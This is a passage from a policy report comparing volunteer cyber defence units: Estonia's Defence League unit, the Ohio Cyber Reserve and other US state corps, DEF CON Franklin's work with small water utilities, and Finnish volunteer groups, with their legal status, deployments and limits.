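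Larger crises had their own procedures in 2013. Under the emergency law of the time, the government could deploy the League for up to 30 days if the interior minister proposed it after consulting the defence minister. Only parliament could declare a state of emergency, and it had never done so, not even in 2007. Kaska and colleagues warned that these differing procedures, together with uncertainty about what the volunteers were allowed to do, would not help anyone respond quickly.

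That warning matters more now that an AI model has broken into a test network in just over five hours. An agency could lose much of that time checking its own capacity, writing the request and waiting for a decision. The paperwork is a smaller obstacle, since leaders may document an urgent duty afterwards. It would help more if the agency and the League agreed in advance which kinds of attack justify a call and which members would answer it.

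### The unit's record

Most of the work that Kaska and colleagues document is training and prevention. The unit held eight cyber defence seminars for government institutions in 2011 and 2012, and held or planned four more in 2013. Its members took part in Locked Shields, an annual exercise of the NATO centre in which teams defend simulated networks against live attacks, and in Spring Storm, the yearly exercise of the Estonian Defence Forces. These exercises let them practise both their technical skills and exchanging information with soldiers and officials.

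Two of the unit's projects dealt with real public systems. Working with the national CERT, the unit supplied schools in Tartu with software that screens network traffic for malicious programs. It also helped install the national electronic voting system and tested its security. Such a test suits volunteers because election dates are known long in advance, so they can plan their evenings around it. The school project suits them because the software keeps working while they are at their jobs, although somebody still has to update it and read its alerts.

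None of this shows how the unit performs in an emergency. When Kaska and colleagues finished their study in September 2013, the government had not yet adopted the procedure for activating the unit, and all their examples are of work the volunteers could schedule. The study contains no response times. The League published its total membership at the time, nearly 14,000 in the core organisation, but not the size of the Cyber Defence Unit.

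The unit's budget is just as hard to isolate, because the study gives no separate sum for cyber defence. The League is funded by membership fees, state funds, donations and income from contracts. The law specified in some detail what equipment the Defence Forces had to supply to the League, but it did not include computers. The unit had to obtain other people's equipment mainly through contracts. That is a weakness for an organisation that might have to analyse a large attack at short notice, because members' own laptops are a poor substitute for a secure laboratory.

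Without figures for members, money and response times, outsiders cannot judge whether the unit could handle several AI-automated intrusions at once.

### How much other countries could copy

Estonia's defence ministry commissioned the study by Kaska and colleagues to encourage similar units abroad. The study openly acknowledges gaps in the law but describes them as "challenges rather than inherent shortcomings", and the ministry's sponsorship is a reason for caution about that judgement. The study presents the unit as a model because of the quality of its design, and does not compare incidents with and without volunteers.

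Latvia comes closest to having copied the Estonian model. In 2014 it set up a cyber defence unit in its National Guard, whose members have civilian jobs in information technology and can support the national CERT and the military. The National Guard belongs to the armed forces, whereas the Estonian Defence League is a separate legal body, so Latvia did not need the same rules on when one organisation may call in the other. Latvia is an easy case because, like Estonia, it borders Russia, has a small population and already had a large volunteer force to which it could add a cyber unit. Its experience is therefore little evidence of how the model would work in a country without these conditions.

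The League itself may be the hardest part to reproduce. It could already vet, insure and discipline volunteers and put them under an officer when the cyber specialists came along. A country without such an organisation would have to build one for a few hundred specialists, or attach them to a body with a different purpose, as Ohio does with its National Guard. The threat from Russia also gives Estonians a reason to join that no recruitment campaign could supply elsewhere. Since the League can do little to force members to turn up, a unit in a safer country would have to depend even more on interesting training.

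Estonia's banks, ministries and voters rely on a shared digital identity system, and specialists from different employers have worked on it together for decades. This probably makes it easier for a volunteer from a bank to understand a ministry's systems. It also gives the specialists a stake in each other's security, because a serious flaw in the shared system would hurt their own employers too. In a country where every agency and company has built its own systems, volunteers would need longer to learn an unfamiliar network.

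Trust is the advantage people mention most often, and Kaska and colleagues consider the personal contacts members make as important as their formal tasks. In a country of 1.4 million people, two referees can often vouch for a candidate from years of working together. In a single national unit for Germany or the United States, the same rule would either exclude most good candidates or become a formality. State or regional units would have less of this problem, because several American states have about as many people as Estonia, and the security staff of one state's banks, universities and utilities can get to know each other through regular exercises.

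The legal provisions are the easiest for other countries to copy, because they do not depend on Estonian society. Any legislature could name the agency that may call for volunteers, decide who directs them on site, and give them that agency's powers for the length of the task. It could also give them a right to take leave from work. A country copying Estonia's leave rules would need to improve them, because the specialists a unit most needs lose the most income when leave is unpaid or compensated at the average wage.

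## Ohio and the other American state cyber corps

An Estonian volunteer who takes leave to deal with an attack usually loses income. Ohio reduces that loss by making its volunteers part of the state militia and paying them when the governor calls them up. Other American states have put their corps under a technology department, an emergency management office or a homeland security office. Where a state puts its corps affects how quickly volunteers can start, which organisations can ask for their help and who is liable if they break something.

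### Civilians in the Ohio militia

In October 2019, Governor Mike DeWine signed Senate Bill 52, which created the Ohio Cyber Reserve. The law placed the Reserve in the organised militia, the state's own military forces, under the adjutant general, who commands the Ohio National Guard. According to the National Governors Association, supporters of the bill adapted an existing law on the Ohio Military Reserve and removed the military language, so legislators already knew the system they were voting on. The arrangement also kept overheads low, and members work in the Guard's armouries.

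The Ohio Revised Code's chapter on the Reserve, *Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Forces*, provides that members train without pay but earn wages once the governor orders them to state active duty. The pay follows the federal civil service scale, so a senior analyst from a bank may still lose money. Like soldiers under federal law, members on duty also have the right to return to their civilian jobs afterwards and relief from some civil obligations while they serve.

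In return, they accept obligations that are unusual for volunteers. Ohio's code of military justice applies to them on active service, and the governor can remove them. Anyone who leaves before the agreed term ends, except because of a disability, may have to repay the cost of training and equipment. Ohio allows permanent residents to join and respond to real attacks, whereas Estonia allows foreigners to help only with training.

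Applicants to the Ohio Cyber Reserve first attend a briefing, then take a skills test from SANS, a company that trains security specialists. The result also helps decide their first position, according to the Reserve's *Join OhCR*. The Reserve checks their criminal record, documents and certificates, and looks for about five years of relevant experience. Members meet monthly in their region for training that other members design and teach.

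The original plan was for ten regional teams, each with specialists in areas such as forensics, network administration and intrusion detection. By late 2021, there were groups in Cleveland, Columbus and Cincinnati, according to the Ohio National Guard's *Ohio Cyber Reserve members train to assist with cybersecurity issues* (2021). Large cities have more specialists to recruit, while the rural places with the weakest defences may wait longer for help. Remote work partly makes up for this, but someone still has to travel when a town has disconnected its whole network.

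### From the first call to recovery

Ohio Homeland Security's *Ohio Cyber Incident Reporting Guidance* (2025) tells a town that needs the Reserve to phone or email the Ohio Cyber Integration Center, the state's coordinating office, which handles all requests for the Reserve and the National Guard. Staff there ask how many devices are on the network, when the town last backed up its data, whether anyone has switched off the infected machines and whether the town has insurance. They open a case and arrange a call with state agencies and, if necessary, the FBI and CISA.

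On that call, the agencies decide whether to cut the town's links to state systems, such as the police database. If the town has asked for the Reserve, its representatives join the call too. A commander must approve the deployment but can do so verbally, which saves time. Once the volunteers start work, the other state agencies leave the call, so the town's technician has fewer people to answer to.

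An attack on Cleveland Municipal Court, some months before this guidance appeared, shows the limits of such help. The court announced the incident on 23 February 2025. The next day, News 5 Cleveland's *Cyber threat shuts down Cleveland Municipal Court for second day* (2025) reported that the Guard and the Reserve were already responding, with the governor's authorisation. They finished on 28 February, according to GovTech's *Nat'l Guard Assisted on Cleveland Municipal Court Cyber Attack*. But on 4 March the court was still closed, its website was down and it had cancelled most hearings. On 10 March the closure was entering its third week, according to TrustedSec's *Cleveland Municipal Court shutdown enters its 3rd week* (2025).

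The volunteers helped investigate the attack. News reports do not list their tasks or separate their work from the Guard's. The court had begun containing the attack on its own and had hired outside specialists for its own investigation, which continued after the state team left.

The long closure is a poor measure of the volunteers' performance, because rebuilding was probably not their job. In *Ohio Cyber Programs and Resources*, a set of training slides from the adjutant general's department, Bell describes recovery as the longest and most expensive phase and expects vendors and insurers to be involved.

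The Reserve seems to have done more after the ransomware attack on Cleveland's city government in June 2024. Harris, in *American City Deals with its Second Week of Cyberattack Fallout*, reports that its members and the FBI were restoring systems as well as investigating. City Hall stayed closed for nearly two weeks, according to Ideastream Public Media's *'Cyber incident' shutters Cleveland Municipal Court for days* (2025). Kim Roy Wilson, the city's technology commissioner, called the volunteers' work on site "critical" to the recovery. Wilson was in a position to know, but the quotation comes from Ohio Cyber Reserve's *Testimonials*, where the Reserve publishes praise from organisations it has helped. The testimonial does not specify which systems the volunteers restored or how long the work would have taken without them.

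The Reserve's first deployment, in early 2021, shows the division of labour with the National Guard more clearly. Attackers had demanded a ransom from a state or local government agency that officials did not name. *Ohio Cyber Reserve member deployed in cybersecurity response* (Beougher, 2021) describes how the Reserve assigned one member, who knew the affected network equipment, to support a Guard team. He worked remotely for four days, and the agency got its network back. A roster of specialists from many employers is well suited to filling such gaps in the Guard's knowledge, because one of them may work every day with a product that nobody in the Guard has used.

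### Michigan's three-year wait

Michigan founded its volunteer cyber corps in 2013 with help from Merit Network, a nonprofit that ran recruitment, and planned ten regional teams of five. The corps could be deployed only for a very large incident. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fighting Cyberattacks With Volunteers* (2017) found that the team had been on standby for three years without being called, although smaller breaches kept occurring.

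The Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017) removed this obstacle from January 2018. An organisation under attack can now ask for help, and the state's technology department can send volunteers without a declaration of emergency. As in New Jersey, volunteers must accept each deployment in writing. Under the Michigan Compiled Laws' *Deployment of Michigan cyber civilian corps volunteers* (2017), a deployment lasts seven days by default, but the department can set a different period or extend the deployment. The short default protects volunteers' jobs and makes the department decide whether they are still needed.

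Michigan's corps has struggled to maintain its roster. The state's auditor general found that 35 of its 99 volunteers at the time had not undergone background checks, Corp! Magazine reported. Two others failed the checks and lost their status. The department agreed to vet volunteers more thoroughly, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Michigan's volunteer cyber corps expands despite critical audit report*. After a review in 2019, it also removed dozens of inactive members, and by 2022 just over 60 remained, compared with the 200 a state commission had recommended. Some good applicants gave up partway through the five entry tests, and the corps was looking for ways to keep them without lowering its standards.

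### Wisconsin trains its own

Wisconsin, by contrast, requires no experience or certificates from new members of its Cyber Response Team. They take courses and can join a deployment only after they have qualified. When putting together a team, the leader tries to include at least one qualified member who has never been on a real incident. Many members work for counties, cities, villages and schools, and the programme invites organisations that have asked for its help to join. A town technician who has been through an attack can then help other towns, and the technician's own town gets a better-trained employee.

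Federal homeland security grants gave the programme an average of nearly $600,000 a year for courses and equipment. The free courses attract people, but some take the certificate and do little else. The programme has found it hard to keep such a large membership active.

In 2022 Wisconsin Emergency Management, part of the state's military department, took over the team's work for local governments and other bodies outside the state administration, while the state's technology division kept responsibility for state agencies. The National Guard often supports the volunteers on site, but its soldiers usually advise and are not authorised to work on the victim's machines. A few Guard members are full-time state employees, partly so that the state has clear legal authority to use them. In a long incident the governor can call up more Guard members, and the volunteers can then work in shifts.

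### Maryland, Texas and New Jersey

Maryland's arrangement is closer to Ohio's. Communications Today identifies Maryland's volunteers as the Cyber Security Unit of the Maryland Defense Force, a state volunteer force separate from the National Guard. Aspen Digital listed Maryland and Texas among the states with active corps in 2025 but gave no membership or deployment figures for either.

Texas has also spent heavily on professionals. StateScoop's *State cyber organizations provide good ROI, UC Berkeley researchers find* describes the new Texas Cyber Command as a $135 million project that is still getting established. That sum is more than 200 times Wisconsin's annual grant for volunteers, although the two programmes serve different purposes.

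New Jersey started its corps in December 2025 without a dedicated law like those in Ohio and Michigan. The state's Domestic Security Preparedness Task Force authorised it, according to ROI-NJ's *N.J. launches civilian cyber resilience corps to strengthen cyber defense* (2025). Because the New Jersey Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Cell (NJCCIC) hosts the corps, the office that receives the first report of an attack can also send the volunteers, whereas in Ohio and Michigan the request has to pass from one agency to another.

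### How the host agency changes the help

Volunteers' liability depends heavily on the legal status their host can give them. The Ohio Revised Code's *No Liability for Negligence While on State Active Duty* (2022) protects militia members from negligence claims over work within their duties. Anyone who accuses a member of malice or recklessness must first sue the state. This protection is stronger than Estonia's, which lets outsiders claim damages from a volunteer.

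However, Ohio's protection applies to people the governor has ordered to active duty, and Reserve members carry out preventive assessments as unpaid volunteers. A member who crashes a water utility's server during an assessment would need protection from another law or an agreement with the utility. This gap matters because assessments are the work volunteers can do most often.

Michigan's volunteers are not part of a militia, so the legislature had to write their protection into the 2017 act. The act gives them immunity from negligence claims for work within the programme, but the state does not compensate them for injuries or damage to their own property. New Jersey's task force could authorise a corps but not change the state's liability law, so its volunteers presumably depend on existing statutes and on the terms that each organisation signs before the volunteers start work.

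The host also affects speed. In 2022 the National Governors Association attributed Ohio's small number of deployments to the rule that the governor must activate the Reserve. Michigan's technology department and Wisconsin's emergency managers can send people without that step, and Wisconsin encourages calls about minor incidents. State help reached Cleveland's court within about a day of the announcement, which suggests that the governor's approval need not take long. The rule may discourage small requests more than it delays large ones. Discouraging small requests is still a problem, because a minor intrusion can become a major one if nobody removes it.

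Officials in Michigan worried that volunteers, being outside the police and the military, might accidentally damage evidence. This had not happened by 2022, but the corps was writing stricter procedures to prevent it. Those procedures also kept the corps out of some incidents in which it could have helped.

The states also differ in whom they help. Ohio's governor may send the Reserve to protect a private business or an individual who asks for help, although the programme concentrates on local governments, small utilities, emergency services and some nonprofits. The Michigan Legislature limited the state's corps to municipal, educational, nonprofit and critical infrastructure organisations. Wisconsin helps private companies only if they run critical infrastructure, partly because security firms might object to a free competitor. A family-owned factory with 30 employees would probably have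 to hire a security firm in any of these states.

### The published record

The National Governors Association published the most recent detailed comparison of Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin in 2022. DVIDS, the US military's media service, published newer figures for Ohio in June 2023.

| State | Host | Who approves a deployment | Members | Incident deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Adjutant general | Governor | More than 100 (2023) | Six in the first three years |
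| Michigan | Technology department | The department | Just over 60 (2022) | "A handful" by 2022 |
| Wisconsin | Emergency management | Emergency managers and the team leader | 216 (2022) | No total given |

Membership figures overstate the number of people available in an emergency. Only 62 of Wisconsin's 216 members were qualified incident responders, and another 28 could carry out assessments. In Ohio, more than 50 of the 80 members in 2022 had trained for at least one of the Reserve's three missions, but one of those missions is teaching and mentoring school students, so some of the trained members may not have been ready to respond to an attack.

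The deployment counts are low for programmes of this size. Ohio's six incidents average two a year, though the pace increased, since the Reserve had carried out only two responses by June 2022. The published record mostly shows that these teams can handle one incident at a time. It contains no case in which a state had to send volunteers to ten towns in the same week.

Preventive work probably takes more of the volunteers' time, but the 2022 comparison gives no total for it in any of the three states and describes Ohio's assessments only as "a number of" missions. It also does not report how long towns waited for help after requesting it. A town deciding whether to include the corps in its emergency plan would find an average wait more useful than a membership total.

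The most serious gap is the lack of any systematic comparison with similar places that had no volunteers. Comparing Cleveland with Clay County does not fill it, and neither does comparing Cleveland with a newer case, Lancaster. Lancaster, an Ohio city of about 42,000 people, found ransomware on its computers on 6 August 2026 and took them offline. Topping (2026), in *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline*, reports that three weeks later the city had recovered about 90% of its data and programs, and might never restore some of the rest for security reasons. Topping mentions outside experts and an insurer but not the Reserve. Lancaster's emergency calls and water service continued throughout, whereas Cleveland's court closed for weeks despite the Reserve's help, but this does not mean that volunteers slow recovery.

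A useful study would compare many incidents and account for the size of the network, the age of the last backup and whether the victim had insurance. Ohio now asks for all of this when a local government reports an attack, and its Integration Center gathers reports on how each case ended. Researchers could use these records to compare towns that received volunteers with similar towns that did not. They would need to account for the severity of each attack, because towns are more likely to ask for help when an attack is severe, which could make the Reserve look less effective than it is. They would also need the state's cooperation, because Ohio exempts cybersecurity information from its public records law.

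### More requests in 2026

Limited evidence suggests that demand is growing. For a guidebook on state programmes, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent six months interviewing officials and volunteers. One person told them that there had been more calls for service in the previous two months than ever before. Grace Menna, who led the work, told StateScoop that this was only an anecdote, but that people who run such programmes are "underwater". StateScoop does not name the programme or give the number of calls. The callers may have been victims of attacks, or towns that had read the year's warnings about AI and wanted an assessment. Menna also helps to lead a national network of cyber volunteers, and the guidebook argues for more state investment, partly by estimating the programmes' economic value.

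In 2026, state technology chiefs reported falling confidence that they could protect government data from AI-enhanced attacks, while many of their budgets stagnated or shrank. Help Net Security lists funding, staff shortages, administration and keeping people involved over the long term among the programmes' main difficulties. The administrative work includes answering requests, checking applicants, scheduling visits and handling agreements. It has to be done during office hours, so it usually requires paid staff rather than extra evening work from volunteers.

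A state law has added to the demand. House Bill 96, in force since 30 September 2025, restricts ransom payments and requires local governments to report every incident to the state within seven days. It also requires them to adopt a cybersecurity programme in line with good practice, but many have nobody who could write one. Bell advises them to book an assessment from the Reserve, and the first stage of the state's free training course for them ends with a visit from Reserve members. CyberOhio, the office that coordinates the state's cybersecurity work, also directs local governments to these assessments.

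Requests for assessments could quickly exceed the Reserve's capacity. If ten local governments in each of Ohio's 88 counties asked for one, and each assessment took four volunteers two days, the work would total 7,040 volunteer-days. If 100 volunteers each gave ten days a year, Michigan's upper limit for training, they would need about seven years to finish, even if they spent no time training or responding to attacks.

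The Reserve can save some of this time. It offers a ready-made security programme, which towns could presumably adapt without waiting for a visit. In earlier assessments, its members also found that local officials knew less about security than expected, so they had to teach the basics before they could examine a network. In 2022, Ohio was considering whether colleges could do that teaching. Now that the new law is in force, having colleges teach the basics would give the volunteers more time for work that needs their experience, such as checking whether a town's backups would survive an attack.

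## DEF CON Franklin and small water utilities

The Ohio Cyber Reserve could need years to assess one state's local governments. DEF CON Franklin, a civic project that sends volunteer hackers to small water utilities, set out to help the whole United States and soon had far more volunteers than it could place. Its first two years tested whether many willing experts could protect thousands of small organisations. So far the volunteers have not been enough, largely because the utilities have too little time to use their help.

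### Hundreds of volunteers, 21 utilities

DEF CON is a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, and many attendees work in corporate security. In August 2024 Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, announced Franklin there as a joint project with the University of Chicago. So many people answered his online call for volunteers that he had to shut down the website, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*. He had 350 names by then and believed he could have collected thousands. By August 2026 the list had grown to nearly 450, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Water Watch Center launches to defend rural utilities from cyberattacks* (2026).

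Far fewer utilities took part. Franklin found them through the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), a nonprofit whose state affiliates serve more than 31,000 utilities. In November 2024 the university's Harris School of Public Policy (2024) announced a first group of six in Utah, Vermont, Indiana and Oregon. When the nine-month pilot ended in August 2025, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the hackers had worked with five. A year later it reported that seven had been in the pilot. Some utilities may have joined late or dropped out, although Braun said in 2025 that all the pilots were continuing.

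In the most complete count, from August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of those utilities. Only about 6% of the people on the volunteer list had therefore received an assignment. The project's own list of seven states omits Idaho, where the town of Wilder took part, so the number of states is uncertain.

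The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. The NRWA says that over 91% of them, or at least 45,500, serve fewer than 10,000 people. News reports also give a figure of 150,000, which includes systems that supply places such as schools, factories and hospitals. Franklin had reached about one small community system in 2,200. At its average pace of one new utility a month, it would need almost 3,800 years to reach the rest. If all 450 volunteers on the list each took one utility, they would cover only 1% of the small systems.

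### What the volunteers did

Franklin matched volunteers to utilities by skill and availability, and adjusted the help to how much security a utility already had. Braun told The Record that every volunteer he had sent out had at least ten years of experience, whereas New Jersey's state corps accepts people with three. Many of Franklin's volunteers had worked in government with security clearances or belonged to security teams at very large companies.

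The work was mostly basic. Some volunteers only answered questions on conference calls, while others visited the plant and guided its staff through specific changes, such as replacing default passwords and turning on multifactor authentication. They also mapped the network, because consultants had often installed equipment without documenting it. Almost none of the utilities had a written plan for responding to an attack, so volunteers helped them write one.

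In Wilder, a town of about 1,500 people, volunteer David Armstrong met a handful of times with Chelsie Johnson, the superintendent of public works. He listed the steps she could take, and she carried them out herself. Johnson then showed officials from neighbouring towns how to set up multifactor authentication. Franklin's count of 21 utilities does not reflect this kind of benefit, which takes no extra volunteer time. But it depends on a local official willing to teach others, as Johnson was, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

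Most volunteers left after solving a particular problem but remained available by phone. This suits people with day jobs, but it leaves the utility without anyone to watch its network. Most of the evidence that the help worked is praise from participants. Franklin has not published a comparison of the utilities it helped with similar ones it did not help.

### Why utilities struggled to accept free help

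Braun had expected all 50,000 utilities to ask for help. Many instead asked why China or Iran would care about a town as small as theirs. Operators also distrusted outsiders, particularly anyone whose advice might lead to new rules and higher water bills. Utilities had joined a lawsuit against the Biden administration's cybersecurity requirements in 2023, partly for this reason. The NRWA's recommendation helped because operators already knew its local staff.

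Willing utilities still had to find the time. Some dropped out because they had to replace lead pipes or deal with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Braun's staff met one utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Johnson said her focus was on "keeping the water running through town and the toilets flushing".

Old equipment limited what a visit could achieve. In Scientific American's *The hackers protecting America’s water supply*, the journalist Eric Geller explains that some utilities run very early versions of Windows, which volunteers can do little to secure beyond adding protection around them. Plant controllers use specialised software that is hard to upgrade, and volunteers do not provide the money to replace it.

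Volunteers from large companies arrived with plans that a three-person utility could not carry out. Some utilities wanted a test to prove that they were already secure, when they first needed basic repairs. Franklin's organisers learned to prepare both sides before their first conversation. Preparing each new pairing takes staff time, so recruiting more volunteers does not by itself produce more visits.

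Franklin studied the free products that security companies offered and found most of them useless to small utilities. Some required the utility to buy an expensive device first, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a separate training pilot that had similar difficulties. The pilot aimed to give up to 200 utilities a free course and a personal coach, but only 72 began and 43 finished. Over half of the utilities that joined through an association completed the course, compared with a third of the others, which supports Franklin's decision to work through the NRWA.

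The institute also credits its coaches with much higher completion rates, 76.7% with a coach and 23.3% without, but these figures cannot be completion rates. Sixty utilities had a coach, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, but only 43 utilities finished in total. The percentages do fit as shares of the utilities that finished, 33 with a coach and 10 without. If so, 10 of the 12 utilities without a coach finished (83%), compared with 33 of the 60 with one (55%). Utilities that declined a coach were probably more capable from the start, so the pilot doesn't show whether coaching helps.

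### The attacks of July 2026

McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that on a Monday morning in late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Attackers had targeted more than 30 of the state's community water systems on 26 and 27 July. According to The Hacker News (2026), Braham asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth operated two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations by hand because of communication problems. Maple Plain kept its services running but declared a local emergency.

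By early August, utilities in about twelve states had reported similar attacks. The intruders targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The Record's *CISA warns of spike in water system attacks* quotes CISA as saying that the intruders changed passwords to lock operators out and altered the controllers' network addresses to disconnect them. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water.

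CISA published its first national count in late August. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports breaches at more than 100 utilities. This goes further than CISA's wording, because an attack on an exposed system may fail and one utility may own several such systems.

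Iran is the main suspect. The United States had been at war with it since 28 February. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 31 July that US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely attacker but had not reached a definitive conclusion. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government instead. On 10 August The Philadelphia Inquirer reported continuing debate about which group within Iran's Revolutionary Guard was responsible. One person familiar with the matter suggested that officials might be reluctant to contradict the president. In late November Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026) still described the attacks as "suspected Iran-linked".

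None of this coverage mentions the attackers using AI, and they would hardly have needed it. Geller describes how they found devices that were reachable from the internet and used a default password.

Franklin's volunteers work on the same weaknesses. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which keeps its water system off the internet, was largely safe from the attacks. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after our water now*, CISA warned about exposed PLCs four days before the Minnesota attacks and afterwards urged utilities to take exposed systems down. The early warning was sound, but a two-person staff may not have had time to read it or known how to follow it.

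The attacks do not show whether a volunteer's visit would have prevented damage. The Record named five of the affected states in early August, and none was on Franklin's list.

### The Water Watch Center

Franklin and the NRWA launched the Water Watch Center on 7 August 2026, less than two weeks after the Minnesota attacks. It gives utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people free managed detection and response (MDR), which most of them could not otherwise afford. According to Cybersecurity Dive, software on the utility's network looks for attacks and weaknesses. When it finds one, the vendor sends the utility an alert and a report. The utility's staff can then fix the problem themselves or ask for a volunteer from Franklin's list.

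Under the new arrangement, volunteers provide second-line help instead of being a utility's first contact. In the pilot, they had to find a utility's problems before they could explain the repairs. Software now does much of the searching, so a volunteer can start from the vendor's report and go only where the staff need help. This should let each volunteer cover more utilities. The arrangement also provides night-time monitoring, which volunteers cannot.

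Volunteers still have one job at the start, connecting each utility to the service. Braun said this had turned out to be among the most expensive parts of the process. If each connection took one volunteer one day, connecting all 45,500 small systems would take each of the 450 volunteers about 100 days. Franklin would need either many more people or a faster way to install the software to reach the "tens of thousands" of utilities that Braun wants to add.

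Franklin pays the vendors from grants and has not announced the price per utility. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, provided the first money. In August Braun was waiting for decisions on two more large grants, and said that the project could pay for its current operations but not for expansion on that scale. The five vendors are Defendify, Legato Security, L1 Secure, Rapid7 and Sentinel Technologies. They already served water utilities, and Franklin wants to compare how they provide the service. The NRWA collects their threat information so that other utilities can be warned when one is attacked.

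The first enrolment figures came on 20 November. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that the center was providing monitoring and assistance in 26 states. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) says more than 100 systems had contacted the center, while Industrial Cyber Brief has "nearly 100". *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (MATR, 2026) makes clear that this total includes utilities that had only expressed interest, so it is a weaker measure than enrolment.

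The first systems were under round-the-clock monitoring by then, but the center had not said publicly how many there were, how many attacks it had detected or how many volunteers it had called out. About 100 inquiries in three and a half months is a faster start than Franklin's 21 utilities in almost two years, though the July attacks probably prompted many of the inquiries. Even if every inquiry led to monitoring, the center would cover only about 0.2% of small community systems.

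Monitoring may also miss the kind of attack that prompted this interest. In SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026), Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group said that MDR helps only if it covers the equipment that runs the plant. Software that monitors office computers may not detect commands sent directly to a PLC. The July attackers often reached controllers through the controllers' own cellular modems, so their traffic may not have crossed the office network. For these utilities, a volunteer who finds the modem and helps disconnect it may prevent more harm than a monitoring service.

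A larger corporate programme concentrates on plant equipment. In October 2026 the consulting firm Accenture, the industrial security company Dragos and the training company SANS promised $10 million for tools, installation and training at up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities. Greig reports that it involves no federal or state government. If 500 utilities take part, the money comes to $20,000 each, a rough guide to what such help costs when professionals provide it.

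The center is also looking at automated defences for utilities that have nobody to act on an alert. With Vanderbilt University, it plans to build digital copies of a few water systems and let AI agents attack and defend them. The researchers hope to eventually use AI defences in real systems throughout the country. Testing on copies is important because a defensive program that wrongly shut off a pump could interrupt the water supply, as an attack would.

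## Volunteers beside national CERTs in Finland and the Netherlands

DEF CON Franklin could place only a small share of its volunteers because each utility needed its own introduction, calls and repairs. Finland's Community Cyber Response Force (Kyber VPK) has the same problem because its experts help one organisation at a time. Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) instead scan the internet for systems with a known flaw and warn the owners, sending about 508,000 warnings in 2024. No government commands the Finnish or Dutch group, and each works alongside a national CERT with legal duties and paid staff.

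### A closed circle in Finland

Kyber VPK's founders include experts from leading Finnish IT companies. According to Svantesson and Haataja, it has a steering group, a main pool of trusted experts, and a larger backup pool of people interested in joining. Most members have long careers in security, and many also take part in defence training.

Suppose a private clinic finds its appointment system locked on a Friday evening. The steering group reads the request, and two members of the main pool have the weekend free. They may spend 20 hours finding how the intruder got in and checking the backups. They can't help anyone else in that time, so a second clinic with the same problem would need another two people. The group also checks organisations' security before an incident and gives public talks, which reach more people per hour of volunteer time.

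Because Kyber VPK never registered as an organisation, it could start work within days of the idea. But victims deal with private individuals, and no legal body can sign a confidentiality agreement for the group or insure its members against mistakes. Svantesson and Haataja report that the Finnish government had some initial concerns about the group but came to view it positively. They don't say how many incidents the group has handled, so its reputation depends heavily on one case.

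### The Vastaamo breach

In October 2020 the Finnish public learned that someone had stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a psychotherapy provider. After the company refused to pay a ransom, the thief began to blackmail patients directly. Thousands of people needed to know what a stranger could do with their identity numbers and therapy notes, and whom to tell.

Kyber VPK wrote a checklist to help victims limit the damage. Svantesson and Haataja report that it appeared before the government offered help, and that officials then used and promoted it. They do not say how many days earlier it appeared. The English version they cite dates from 8 November, more than two weeks after the breach became public, so the version that preceded the government's help was probably an earlier one in Finnish.

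The checklist let a small group help far more people than its members could have spoken to, because writing it took the same work however many people read it. A few experts could publish it as soon as they were satisfied with the wording, whereas an official body might have needed several agencies to agree first. The checklist was no help in recovering the stolen records, and nobody has measured how many patients followed it.

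### The CTI League

In March 2020, the same month Kyber VPK started, the Israeli researcher Ohad Zaidenberg and three colleagues founded the CTI (cyber threat intelligence) League to protect hospitals during the pandemic. It was far larger than Kyber VPK, with about 1,400 members in more than 70 countries within weeks. Members looked for hospital systems with known flaws, warned the hospitals or their national CERTs, and asked internet companies to remove fraudulent websites. In its first report, the league counted more than 2,800 criminal sites and other assets taken down and about 2,000 weaknesses found at healthcare organisations, but it did not show how many of those weaknesses the organisations fixed.

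The league's public activity dwindled over the next two years, most likely because it depended on an emergency. During lockdowns, security specialists had free evenings and a shared purpose, but they lost both as offices reopened. Checking new members and sorting their findings was also unpaid work that grew with every recruit. No single state had reason to take over a network spread across 70 countries. Kyber VPK had less to maintain because its few members worked in one country, where many also met through defence training.

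### Finland's local cyber defence units

The Finnish Defence Forces have tried a more formal way of bringing volunteers to local communities. In September 2023 they described a field trial of local cyber defence in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland. The trial's units combine volunteers with conscripts trained in cyber defence, and their task is to assist the surrounding community.

According to Svantesson and Haataja, the National Defence Training Association (MPK) is to train the volunteers. MPK has coordinated voluntary defence training since 1993. The state funds it, but most of its instructors are volunteers. Its courses range from basic security for any citizen to war games for experts. It also selects and trains Finland's team for Locked Shields, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, which the team won in 2022.

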